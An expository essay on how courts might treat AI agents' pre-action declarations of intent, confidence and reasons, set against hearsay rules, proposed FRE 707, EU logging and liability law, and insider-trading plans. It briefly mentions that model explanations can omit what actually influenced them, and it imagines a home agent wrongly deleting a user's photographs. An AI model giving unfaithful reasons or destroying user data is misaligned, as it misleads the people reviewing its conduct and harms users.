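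*Palmer v. Hoffman*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1943, is the leading case on records that a company makes with litigation in mind. A train had struck a car at a crossing, injuring the driver and killing his wife. The train's engineer gave a statement to a railroad official two days later and died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement as a record made in the regular course of business. The Court refused to admit it, and said of such reports that "their primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading". It also warned that if such reports were admitted, any business could set up a regular system for recording its own version of accidents and use those reports in its defence.

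The vendor could make the same objection to declarations, especially if the company's policies described them as protection against claims. The company would have a good answer in the timing, since the agent wrote its declaration before anything had gone wrong, whereas the engineer already knew about the accident when he gave his statement. It could also answer that it uses declarations in its ordinary work, where the enforcement component checks them against the operator's rules before letting a payment through. Later courts have mostly treated *Palmer* as a case about untrustworthy motives and have not excluded every record that a business expected to need in court.

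The agent's written explanation is more vulnerable to the objection than the category or the confidence figure. Sato's component does not have to pass the explanation to the operator's rules, so the explanation is mainly useful in a later review. Monthly reading by the company's auditors would help show an ordinary business purpose, but the vendor's argument would be stronger if nobody opened the explanations until the lawsuit.

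ComplexDiscovery presents a debate on the related claim that an agent's log is "the first draft of its operator's defense". Its example is a company that records who approved an action but not how long the request was on the screen. The record can prove that somebody approved the action, but leaves no way to prove whether they thought about it. In the debate, the tutor accepts that people design logs but rejects the inference that they do so defensively, since engineers usually choose fields with cost and debugging in mind. The narrower conclusion is that lawyers should request the log's design documents as well as the log.

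### Statements of intent

Rule 803(3) appears to cover declared intent because it admits statements of a speaker's state of mind at the time, including motive, intent and plan. In *Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Hillmon* (1892), a man had written in letters that he intended to travel with Hillmon, and the Supreme Court allowed the letters as evidence that he did. By analogy, the record "pay approved invoice 1187" would be evidence that the agent planned to pay that invoice and then did.

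The exception does not cover a statement of belief that a party offers to prove the fact believed, so the company could not use it to prove that a manager had approved the invoice or that the account belonged to the supplier. The exception would add little in the payment case, since the bank's record already shows the payment.

The reason for the state-of-mind exception may also not apply to agents. Courts trust statements of present intent partly because people usually know what they intend when they speak. Whether an agent has a state of mind is debatable, and experiments show that models' explanations often leave out influences that changed their answers. A judge who extended the exception to agents would be assuming the accuracy that these experiments call into question.

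### Which side offers the declaration

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by a party, or by its employees or agents about matters within their work, is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against that party. If a human clerk had written "account looks new, paying anyway", the vendor could use the note against the company. The company could not use this rule to offer a clerk's note of "all details checked" in its own favour and would need an exception, such as the one for business records.

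This difference disappears if an AI agent's declaration is not a "statement" at all. The hearsay rule then doesn't stop either side from using the declaration, and the company can put its agent's favourable account before the jury more easily than its clerk's. This is odd, because an innocent reason given by an agent is usually much weaker evidence than an admission.

If courts began to treat declarations as hearsay, the difference would return only if the vendor could attribute them to the company. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as agents in the legal sense. The vendor might instead argue that the company had adopted the declaration as its own, for example by sending it to an insurer to support a claim.

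### Proposed Rule 707

US rulemakers have focused on whether AI output is reliable rather than on whether it is hearsay. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule covers an expert who uses an AI tool to reach an opinion. Furman's committee worries about a witness who merely "pressed the button" and presents the output without knowing how the system works, because Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that witness.

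The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same testimony from a witness. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and many commenters thought its scope too wide. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", read literally, includes a computer printout. According to the law firm Proskauer, trial lawyers worried that the proposal would affect location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already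 covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. The criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) asked the committee to pause before adopting the proposal.

Supporters of the rule included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argues in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny. Some critics worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's reply is persuasive on this point, but it does not answer the complaint about the rule's scope. Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions".

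In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not recommend adopting it. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, also decided not to advance the rule and left it for further study. The new text would need another round of public comment, so it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

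The drafting committee then planned a symposium for its autumn meeting, on 15 October according to LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026). The symposium was meant to decide whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. No decision to publish either draft appears to have followed by early December. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

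Utah's legislature has already created its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. The rule largely spells out the state's existing rule on experts, according to Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes* (2026). In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, expected the text in November.

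### A confidence figure as expert opinion

The federal proposal would cover only output "tantamount to an expert opinion" (Bloomberg Law, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026). Whether that includes a declared confidence figure depends on how a court would treat the same evidence from a person. If a clerk testified "I was fairly sure the payment was right", that would describe a state of mind and Rule 702 would not apply, but a fraud analyst's testimony that the payment had a 93 per cent chance of being correct would be an expert opinion.

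The 0.93 has features of both, so whether Rule 707 applies would probably depend on why the company offered it. If the company used the figure to prove that the payment was low-risk, the figure would serve the same purpose as the analyst's opinion, and the company should expect the rule to apply. If the company offered it only to show what information the manager had, its accuracy would not be at issue and the rule would probably not apply. The rule would probably not cover the declared goal either, since nobody needs expertise to state which invoice they are about to pay.

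Where the rule did apply, the committee's draft note lists factors for a judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable, although studies showing a low error rate may overcome that problem.

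The best evidence for the agent's stated confidence of 0.93 would be its calibration results on the same kind of payment. General research would hurt the company's case, because it has mostly found that agents are overconfident.

### Bellin's proposal to use the hearsay rule

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), starts from the same gap that worried the committee, which is that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally exclude it. Bellin would apply that rule to AI and use its exceptions to identify the evidence that courts should admit.

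Courts exclude hearsay when the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The committee's view that an AI system cannot be cross-examined is therefore not a strong objection to applying the hearsay rule, and could equally be a reason to apply it.

More seriously, many hearsay exceptions depend on assumptions about people. Courts trust a statement against the speaker's own interest, for example, because people seldom admit something damaging unless they believe it, but an agent has no money or liberty to lose. Where an AI system has a known error rate, a judge can learn more from that rate than from the category its output falls into. Courts could admit such output under Rule 807, the exception for other trustworthy statements, but they would have to examine its reliability much as they would under Rule 707. Lawmakers would also have to define which software makes "statements", or the map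 marker in *Lizarraga-Tirado* might become hearsay.

The two proposals seem to suit different fields of a declaration. A stated reason resembles testimony, and an outsider can rarely measure how often such reasons are true. An expert can, however, test how well confidence figures are calibrated. The table shows how the current rules and the two proposals would probably treat four uses of an agent's entries.

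| What a party offers the entry to prove | Current hearsay rule | Bellin's proposal | Revised Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had received a warning about the account | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the warning's truth is not at issue | Probably does not apply |
| The agent planned to pay invoice 1187 | Probably does not apply | Hearsay, perhaps within the state-of-mind exception | Probably does not apply |
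| A manager had approved the invoice | Probably does not apply to the agent's own words | Hearsay, unless the business-records exception fits | Probably does not apply |
| The payment had a 93 per cent chance of being correct | Probably does not apply | Hearsay, unless an exception fits | Probably applies |

### Weight once the jury sees it

Admitting an AI system's output can put the opposing party at a disadvantage. A human expert has to answer questions in front of the jury, but the revised Rule 707 would let a party present admitted AI output without a witness. The draft note acknowledges that this may make the output harder to attack. It suggests that the judge consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted the October symposium to examine whether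 a party can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

The opponent can still challenge the entry, and the note mentions contradictory data, expert testimony and earlier inconsistent output as ways to do it. In the payment case, the vendor could show that the agent had declared 0.9 or more before most of its past mistakes. It could also rerun the same model on the same inputs and show the jury any different explanations the model gave. That requires the inputs and the model version, so if a party kept neither, its entry is hard to attack or defend. A judge sitting without a jury may give such an entry little weight.

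### The English presumption and the Post Office cases

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless whoever challenges it can point to some evidence of a fault. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission criticised it, and left courts with an older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments.

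The Post Office scandal showed how hard it can be to challenge computer records in court. In 1999 the Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Many of the shortfalls Horizon reported did not exist. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. The defendants had no access to Fujitsu's records of known errors, and the Post Office often failed to disclose what it knew.

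In a civil case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court found in December 2019 that software errors could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

The same imbalance could arise with AI agents. A customer who disputes an agent's log will rarely have the prompts, the model or reports of earlier failures, while the operator or vendor may have all three. If the court presumed that the agent had worked properly, the customer would need to get evidence of a fault from the operator or vendor, which would have the most reason to deny one.

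It is also unclear what working properly would mean for a language model. The software in the payment case arguably worked as designed, and the money still went to a fraudster. The presumption could reasonably support a finding that the enforcement component stored the declaration correctly, but it gives no good reason to believe the explanation in the declaration.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. This did not itself change the law, and the presumption still appears to be in force. Any reform would face the same problem of scope as Rule 707, since a rule requiring proof for every computer record would bring back the burdens that led Parliament to repeal section 69.

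In English civil cases, a court cannot exclude evidence just because it is hearsay. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, the judge instead decides how much weight to give it, considering factors such as a motive to misrepresent. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 sets a stricter rule for criminal cases. When a machine's representation of a fact depends on information a person supplied, the court can admit it only if that information is proved to have been accurate. If the agent had declared "account belongs to the supplier" on the basis of the fraudster's email, a prosecutor could not use the declaration to prove that the supplier owned the account.

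### Courts that weigh evidence freely

Many other courts have few rules that exclude evidence and rely mostly on the judge's assessment of it. In German civil cases, the judge must decide whether a factual claim is true after considering all the evidence and the hearing, under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* can also accept relevant information that an ordinary court would exclude. In such a court or tribunal, the company could probably present the declaration without arguing over whether software is a "person", and both sides could focus on whether the declaration is accurate.

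Courts that assess evidence freely may still apply presumptions on narrower points. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts presume that a qualified electronic timestamp, issued by an approved provider, shows the correct date and time and that the data attached to it has not changed since. The company could use one to establish that its agent had declared 0.93 before the €48,000 left the account. The vendor would have to disprove the entry's timing or integrity, but it could dispute the figure itself without overcoming any presumption.

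## Duties to keep and hand over agent records

A court can weigh a declaration only if somebody kept it and the side that needs it can obtain it. In the EU, the AI Act sets rules for keeping logs, and new product liability rules give some claimants access to them. US courts mostly apply the ordinary rules on exchanging documents before trial. None of these laws requires an agent to state its reasons before it acts.

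### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review explains. They also include AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not be high-risk, but one that chooses which job applicants to interview would be.

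Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep these logs. Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Both retention duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and data-protection law can change the period.

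These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

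### Events or reasons

Article 12 calls for a level of "traceability" that suits the system's purpose. It requires logging of events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, gives little support for reading "traceability" as a duty to record why the system acted, and it does not contain the words "reason" or "intent".

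The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article does not require a record of why the system found a match, even for this sensitive technology.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a better argument that a bare list of events is not enough. It argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from confusion about delegation or oversight. For example, a log of applicants' scores would not show whether a recruiter knew they were supposed to check the rejections. But the remedy is mostly to record more events, such as handovers and overrides, and other software can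 do that without an explanation from the agent.

Article 86 of the Act comes closer to requiring reasons, because it gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. ComplexDiscovery reports that this right became applicable on 2 August 2026. A deployer could use the agent's declarations to prepare its explanation, but it would risk passing on a false reason.

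If a high-risk system writes declarations automatically, they are arguably part of the logs that the deployer must keep for six months. A deployer that did not want to keep them could turn the feature off.

### The draft logging standard

Companies will probably look to technical standards for the details. A European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to create a presumption that companies following it comply with the relevant parts of the Act. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, EN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was at the enquiry stage, an earlier step. Voting on the final draft opened on 28 August, but there appears to have been no result by early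 December.

The earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows logs to include inputs, outputs, decisions and "annotations", notes that a person or system adds for context. A declaration could count as an annotation, but the draft's description of logs lists annotations only as a possibility. VDE's summary of the information to log focuses on errors, including their severity, any retries, and whether the system referred the problem to a person. The €48,000 payment caused no error, so a log designed around this list might contain little more than the request and its outcome.

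The draft's documentation rules may be more useful to an investigator. They require a provider to justify its criteria for which events to log and any limits it sets for privacy or storage reasons. If the log did not record changes to bank details, the written justification could show whether the provider had considered the risk and decided not to record them.

### Damage under the new product liability rules

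The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

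The directive would not help the company recover its €48,000, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim only for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work, so a purely financial loss is not enough.

But suppose the same vendor launches a home version of its agent in 2027 that pays household bills and clears out old invoices. A user's folder of family photographs disappears. The user has no backup and pays a specialist €2,400 to recover the files. The directive covers this loss, and the vendor cannot exclude liability for it in its terms of service.

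The user suspects the agent but has no access to its log, which is on the vendor's servers. Under Article 9 of the directive, the user must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A record from the storage service showing that the folder disappeared while the agent was running might be enough. The court must then require the vendor to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document, and can require the vendor to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

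### What happens if the log is missing

Article 10 sets out when the court must presume a defect. The vendor can rebut each presumption but may struggle to do so without a log.

| What happened to the log | Likely effect on the user's claim |
|---|---|
| The vendor discloses it, and it shows the agent deleting the folder by mistake | The user can use it to prove the defect and its cause |
| The vendor has it but does not disclose it | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
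| The vendor never built in logging that the law required | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to protect against this kind of damage |
| The law required no log, and the vendor kept none | No automatic presumption, but the user may qualify for help because of the difficulty of proof |
| The vendor deleted it after 30 days, before anyone complained | Unclear, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence at the vendor's disposal |

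The third row will rarely apply to a home agent, because the AI Act does not require logs for systems outside its high-risk categories. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that nobody yet knows how courts will distinguish a technical lapse in disclosure from a failure to provide key information.

If the court presumes a defect, the user must still show that the defect caused the loss of the photographs. The court presumes this causal link if the product's defectiveness "has been established" and the damage is typical of that defect. The directive does not specify whether a presumed defect counts as an established one.

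Another presumption can help with both problems. If proving a defect or causal link is excessively difficult despite any disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The user would not have to explain how the model works or why it is hard to understand. The storage record, together with similar complaints from other users, might be enough.

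A declaration would have a limited role in such a case. If it read "delete folder of old invoices", it would help show that the agent had mistaken the photographs for invoices. A declaration citing a user's instruction to delete the photographs would help the vendor only if other evidence confirmed the instruction. If the instruction instead came from a criminal's email, the vendor could not use the criminal's involvement to reduce its liability for a defective agent.

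The proposed *EU AI Liability Directive* would have harmonised the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, leaving those claims to national rules.

### Discovery in the United States

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) explains that courts treat AI prompts, outputs and logs like other electronic records. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve output logs and later cleared the way for it to hand over millions of anonymised ChatGPT logs. Parties could request an agent's declarations just as easily.

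The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate litigation. For the company that paid the fraudster, this would probably be soon after it discovered the loss. It would then have to suspend any automatic deletion of the agent's records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can order measures to cure the harm if a party loses electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell jurors to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. The rule does not penalise a company for never recording the agent's reasons.

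A party that wants to use experiments on an agent as evidence may also have to disclose the unsuccessful ones. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes an order in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* about tests that one side wanted to present through witnesses. The court required that side to produce all the prompts and outputs those witnesses and its investigators had used, including unsuccessful attempts. By the same reasoning, if the company re-ran its payment agent 50 times and a witness described the three runs that helped its case, the vendor could ask for the other 47.

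### *Heppner* and *Gilbarco*

Two protections can keep documents out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Proskauer reports that on 10 February 2026, two federal courts reached different conclusions about whether these protections covered material from AI tools.

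In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant used the consumer version of Claude to prepare documents, then sent them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because Claude's privacy policy undermined any claim of confidentiality and the defendant had not acted on a lawyer's instructions. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge protected as work product the use of tools such as ChatGPT by a plaintiff who had no lawyer. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the judge reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose the material to an opponent.

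The *Gilbarco* judge did not rule on attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. The law firm Wilson Elser thinks whether material is protected depends on who created it, why, and how it relates to the litigation strategy.

By that test, an agent's routine declaration before a payment would probably get no protection in either court, because the agent writes it for business rather than for a lawsuit. The courts' disagreement matters more for explanations requested afterwards. If an employee asks the agent why it paid the fraudster, the vendor may be able to obtain the answer. The company would have a better claim to work-product protection if its lawyer had directed the questioning for the lawsuit and used a confidential system, but the underlying log would still be open to discovery.

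### Why a company might record less

Because opponents can demand these records, operators have a reason not to create them. A declaration may contain a warning that counts as notice of a risk. Spencer Fane advises companies against keeping every prompt and output indefinitely. ComplexDiscovery's tutorial describes ordinary engineering choices that limit what a log can later prove, such as keeping it for 30 days instead of 400 or recording only one request in 100. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company made such a choice to save money or to avoid liability.

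Presumptions can reverse this incentive. Suppose 100 users of the home agent each claim €2,400, and the agent was at fault in 40 cases.

- With complete logs, the 40 valid claims succeed and the vendor pays €96,000.
- Without logs, and with the burden of proof on the users, perhaps only 10 can prove their claims. The vendor pays €24,000, so it saves money by keeping no records.
- Without logs, but with defect and causation presumed, the vendor might manage to disprove only 10 claims. It pays the other 90 users €216,000.

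These invented figures show why the third row of the table matters. The law gives vendors a reason to keep the logs it requires, but it does not require declarations. A vendor could therefore keep a complete action log and face no presumption for leaving out the agent's reasons and warnings. It might still record them if they helped it find faults or satisfy its insurer.

### Keeping records and erasing them

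The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and in some circumstances people can have their data erased. The Product Liability Directive leaves these rules unchanged. Declarations are likely to contain personal data. A payroll agent might write "advance requested because employee's child is in hospital", while its action log would show only a payment.

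The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. These exceptions help with a known dispute, or with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs once that applies. They give weaker support for keeping every declaration in case somebody sues. But a claimant under the Product Liability Directive generally has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable, and can sue up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some slow-developing injuries. A deployer could therefore meet the six-month minimum, delete its logs and lack the evidence it needs when someone later brings a claim.

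A hash chain makes erasure harder because deleting an old entry breaks the link to the next one. If the chain holds only a hash of the personal details, as in Sharif's format, the company can erase the details without breaking the chain. But a plain hash of a name or account number may still identify someone, because an outsider can hash likely values until one matches. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to the details before hashing them, then erase that number along with the details.

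Erasure also removes evidence, but a company could limit the loss by setting different retention periods for different fields. It might keep the payee, the amount and the approval for as long as a claim is possible, and erase the agent's written explanation after a year unless a dispute has begun. If a dispute began later, the company would still have good evidence of what the agent did and who approved it, but not the agent's stated reason.

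## Trade pre-clearance and pre-arranged trading plans

Financial firms kept records of intended trades, and of who had approved them, long before AI agents existed. These records are meant to prevent insider trading, which is buying or selling a security on the basis of important information the public does not have, in breach of a duty of trust. In pre-clearance, an employee asks a compliance officer for permission shortly before a trade. Under Rule 10b5-1, a US regulation, an executive can write a trading plan months ahead and later rely on it as a defence. Researchers have years of data on both practices, which provide some evidence of how people behave when declaring a trade in advance can protect them.

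### How pre-clearance works

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm wants to sell 500 shares in a drug company. The analyst sends the compliance officer a request naming the company and the number of shares, and often has to certify that they have no inside information. The officer checks the request against the firm's own records, such as a list of companies it has inside information about and the orders it is about to place for clients. An approval usually lasts only a few days, because the analyst might learn something new in the meantime. After the sale, the broker sends the firm the trade confirmation. The officer compares it with the approval, and the two won't match if the analyst sold 5,000 shares.

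US law requires much less than this. Rule 204A-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to investment advisers' staff who have access to sensitive information about clients' trades. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires advance approval only for investments in initial public offerings and certain private offerings. Staff must report their other trades within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless the firm already has the broker's confirmation or statement. The SEC's release adopting the rule, in the Federal Register (2004), describes general pre-clearance as a common practice that firms should consider. It mentions procedures for deciding who may approve a trade, how long an approval lasts, how to revoke it, and how to check approvals against brokers' confirmations.

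Rule 17j-1 requires people who make investment recommendations for funds to get similar approvals. It also prohibits fund insiders from making materially untrue statements to the fund when they trade in securities that it holds or is considering buying. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the firm must keep its reasons for each approval on file for at least five years, but neither rule requires employees to explain why they want to trade.

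Most large companies go beyond the legal minimum. Gibson Dunn's *Survey of S&P 100 Insider Trading Policies* (2025) found that 98 per cent of the policies required at least directors and senior executives to get approval before trading. Most policies also impose blackout periods, which run from around the end of each quarter, or some weeks earlier, until a day or two after the company publishes its results.

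### Approval and insiders' profits

*Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor, 2011) used companies' written policies to compare insiders' profits where the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, had to approve each trade with profits where no such rule existed. A 2008 draft used the policies of 260 US companies, according to Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*.

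After adjusting for risk, insider trades earned 0.03 per cent a day when they did not need approval and lost 0.01 per cent a day when they did. Over 180 days the gap comes to 7.2 per cent, or $36,000 on a trade of $500,000. Blackout periods alone did not have this effect. About 24 per cent of all insider trades took place during blackout periods, and those trades earned 0.06 per cent a day unless the general counsel had to approve them.

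Companies chose their own policies, but Jagolinzer and colleagues found evidence that the stricter companies did not simply have more honest executives or fewer secrets to exploit. Companies with approval rules had not had lower insider profits in earlier periods, and the rules were more common where insiders had more private information.

The study supports having an approver, but it did not test whether a signed certificate adds anything. A general counsel often knows about an unannounced merger or a bad quarter and can refuse a trade whatever the insider certifies.

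### A written plan as a defence

Executives who receive much of their pay in shares may know something confidential about their company at almost any time, which makes it hard for them to sell safely. The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 to give them a way to do so. Its current text, in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, puts the burden of proof on the person claiming the defence. An executive who relies on a written plan has to show three things:

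- they adopted the plan before becoming aware of the inside information
- the plan fixed the amount, price and date of the trades, set a formula for them, or gave the executive no further influence over them
- the trade followed the plan

An executive who departs from the amount, price or timing set in the plan loses the defence for that trade. This test is much stricter than the commitment check in Sato's format, which compares only action names.

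Even so, executives seem to have used plans to their advantage. In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Jagolinzer found that sales under plans tended to come after good company performance and before bad, and were more profitable than sales by colleagues without plans. The December 2006 draft covered about 117,000 trades by 3,246 executives at 1,241 companies (Insurance Journal, 2007). According to an article on Mondaq, trades under plans in that draft beat the market by more than 6 per cent over six months, compared with 1.9 per cent for trades by colleagues without plans.

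*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Quinn, Tayan and two co-authors, 2021) studied a larger set of plans. The sample covered 20,595 plans and 55,287 sales worth $105.3 billion between January 2016 and May 2020, according to Vega Economics (2021). The paper identified three warning signs: a short gap between adopting the plan and selling, a plan for a single sale, and a plan adopted and used just before an earnings announcement. As Cooley PubCo (2021) points out, the study could not establish whether any particular executive had traded on inside information.

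Some of the suspicious pattern may have an innocent cause. If a plan instructs the broker to sell whenever the price reaches $60, the sale will always follow a rise, whether or not the executive has inside information. Sen (2008), in *Are Pre-planned Insider Sales Strategically Timed?*, showed that this biases the usual estimates of how the price moves after a sale, and found no significant difference in share performance after sales inside and outside plans. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), in *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, found that chief executives' sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than their other sales. The evidence of abuse is therefore stronger for plans with the warning signs than for plans in general.

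### Profiting from an honest plan

An executive who adopted a plan honestly can also gain by cancelling it selectively. Suppose an executive plans to sell 10,000 shares in June, when the price will be $50. In May the executive learns confidential news that will move the price in July, either down to $40 or up to $60, with equal probability. If the news is bad, the executive lets the plan run and sells at $50. If it is good, the executive cancels and keeps shares that will be worth $60. The executive averages $55 a share, compared with $50 for someone who always follows the plan, so the right to cancel is worth $50,000.

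The SEC reasoned at the time that securities fraud under its rules required an actual trade, so cancelling a planned trade was hard to punish. A log of completed actions has the same weakness because it leaves out abandoned plans. Sato's format avoids this by keeping every declaration.

### The 2022 reform

The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022 through *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), citing concerns about abuse. Directors and officers must now wait to trade under a plan until the later of 90 days after adopting it and two business days after the company publishes results for the quarter in which they adopted it, up to a maximum of 120 days. An officer who adopted a plan on 10 January 2026, at a company that published its first-quarter results on 6 May, had to wait until 8 May. Directors and officers must also certify in the plan that they are not aware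 of inside information and are acting in good faith. The rule now requires good faith after adoption as well, bars most overlapping plans, and limits people to one single-trade plan in 12 months.

*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) examined 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 to 1.7 per cent. Most of the early sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption. Plan sales also became less likely to precede a fall in share price or disappointing earnings.

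The improvement was incomplete. Executives who had previously sold soon after adopting plans continued to trade opportunistically outside them. Share prices also tended to rise after executives cancelled plans. This suggests that executives still cancel selectively, although Kim and colleagues lacked complete pre-reform data for comparison.

Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, reached a less favourable conclusion from 158,000 sales. They agree that the reform closed the loopholes, but found no decline in executives' abnormal returns. They suggest that some executives had restrained themselves before the reform, and that others then moved their opportunistic trades to the edge of what the new rule allowed. The two studies differ on whether the reform reduced insiders' advantage or only changed how they used it.

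The cause of the improvement that Kim and colleagues found is also uncertain. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026) point out in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* that law firms had been urging companies since 2020 to strengthen their own controls. The improvement was greatest at companies with weak controls, which could be because the new rule constrained their executives directly or because those companies had introduced better approval procedures. Nobody has separated the effect of the new certificate from that of the waiting period.

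### A plan that did not protect its author

Terren Peizer was executive chairman of Ontrak, a US healthcare company. In 2021 he learned that Ontrak was likely to lose its largest customer, adopted two trading plans and began selling his Ontrak shares almost immediately. Six days after he adopted the second plan, Ontrak announced that the customer had left, and its shares fell by more than 40 per cent. Prosecutors calculated that he avoided more than $12.5 million in losses. A federal jury convicted him of securities fraud and insider trading in June 2024.

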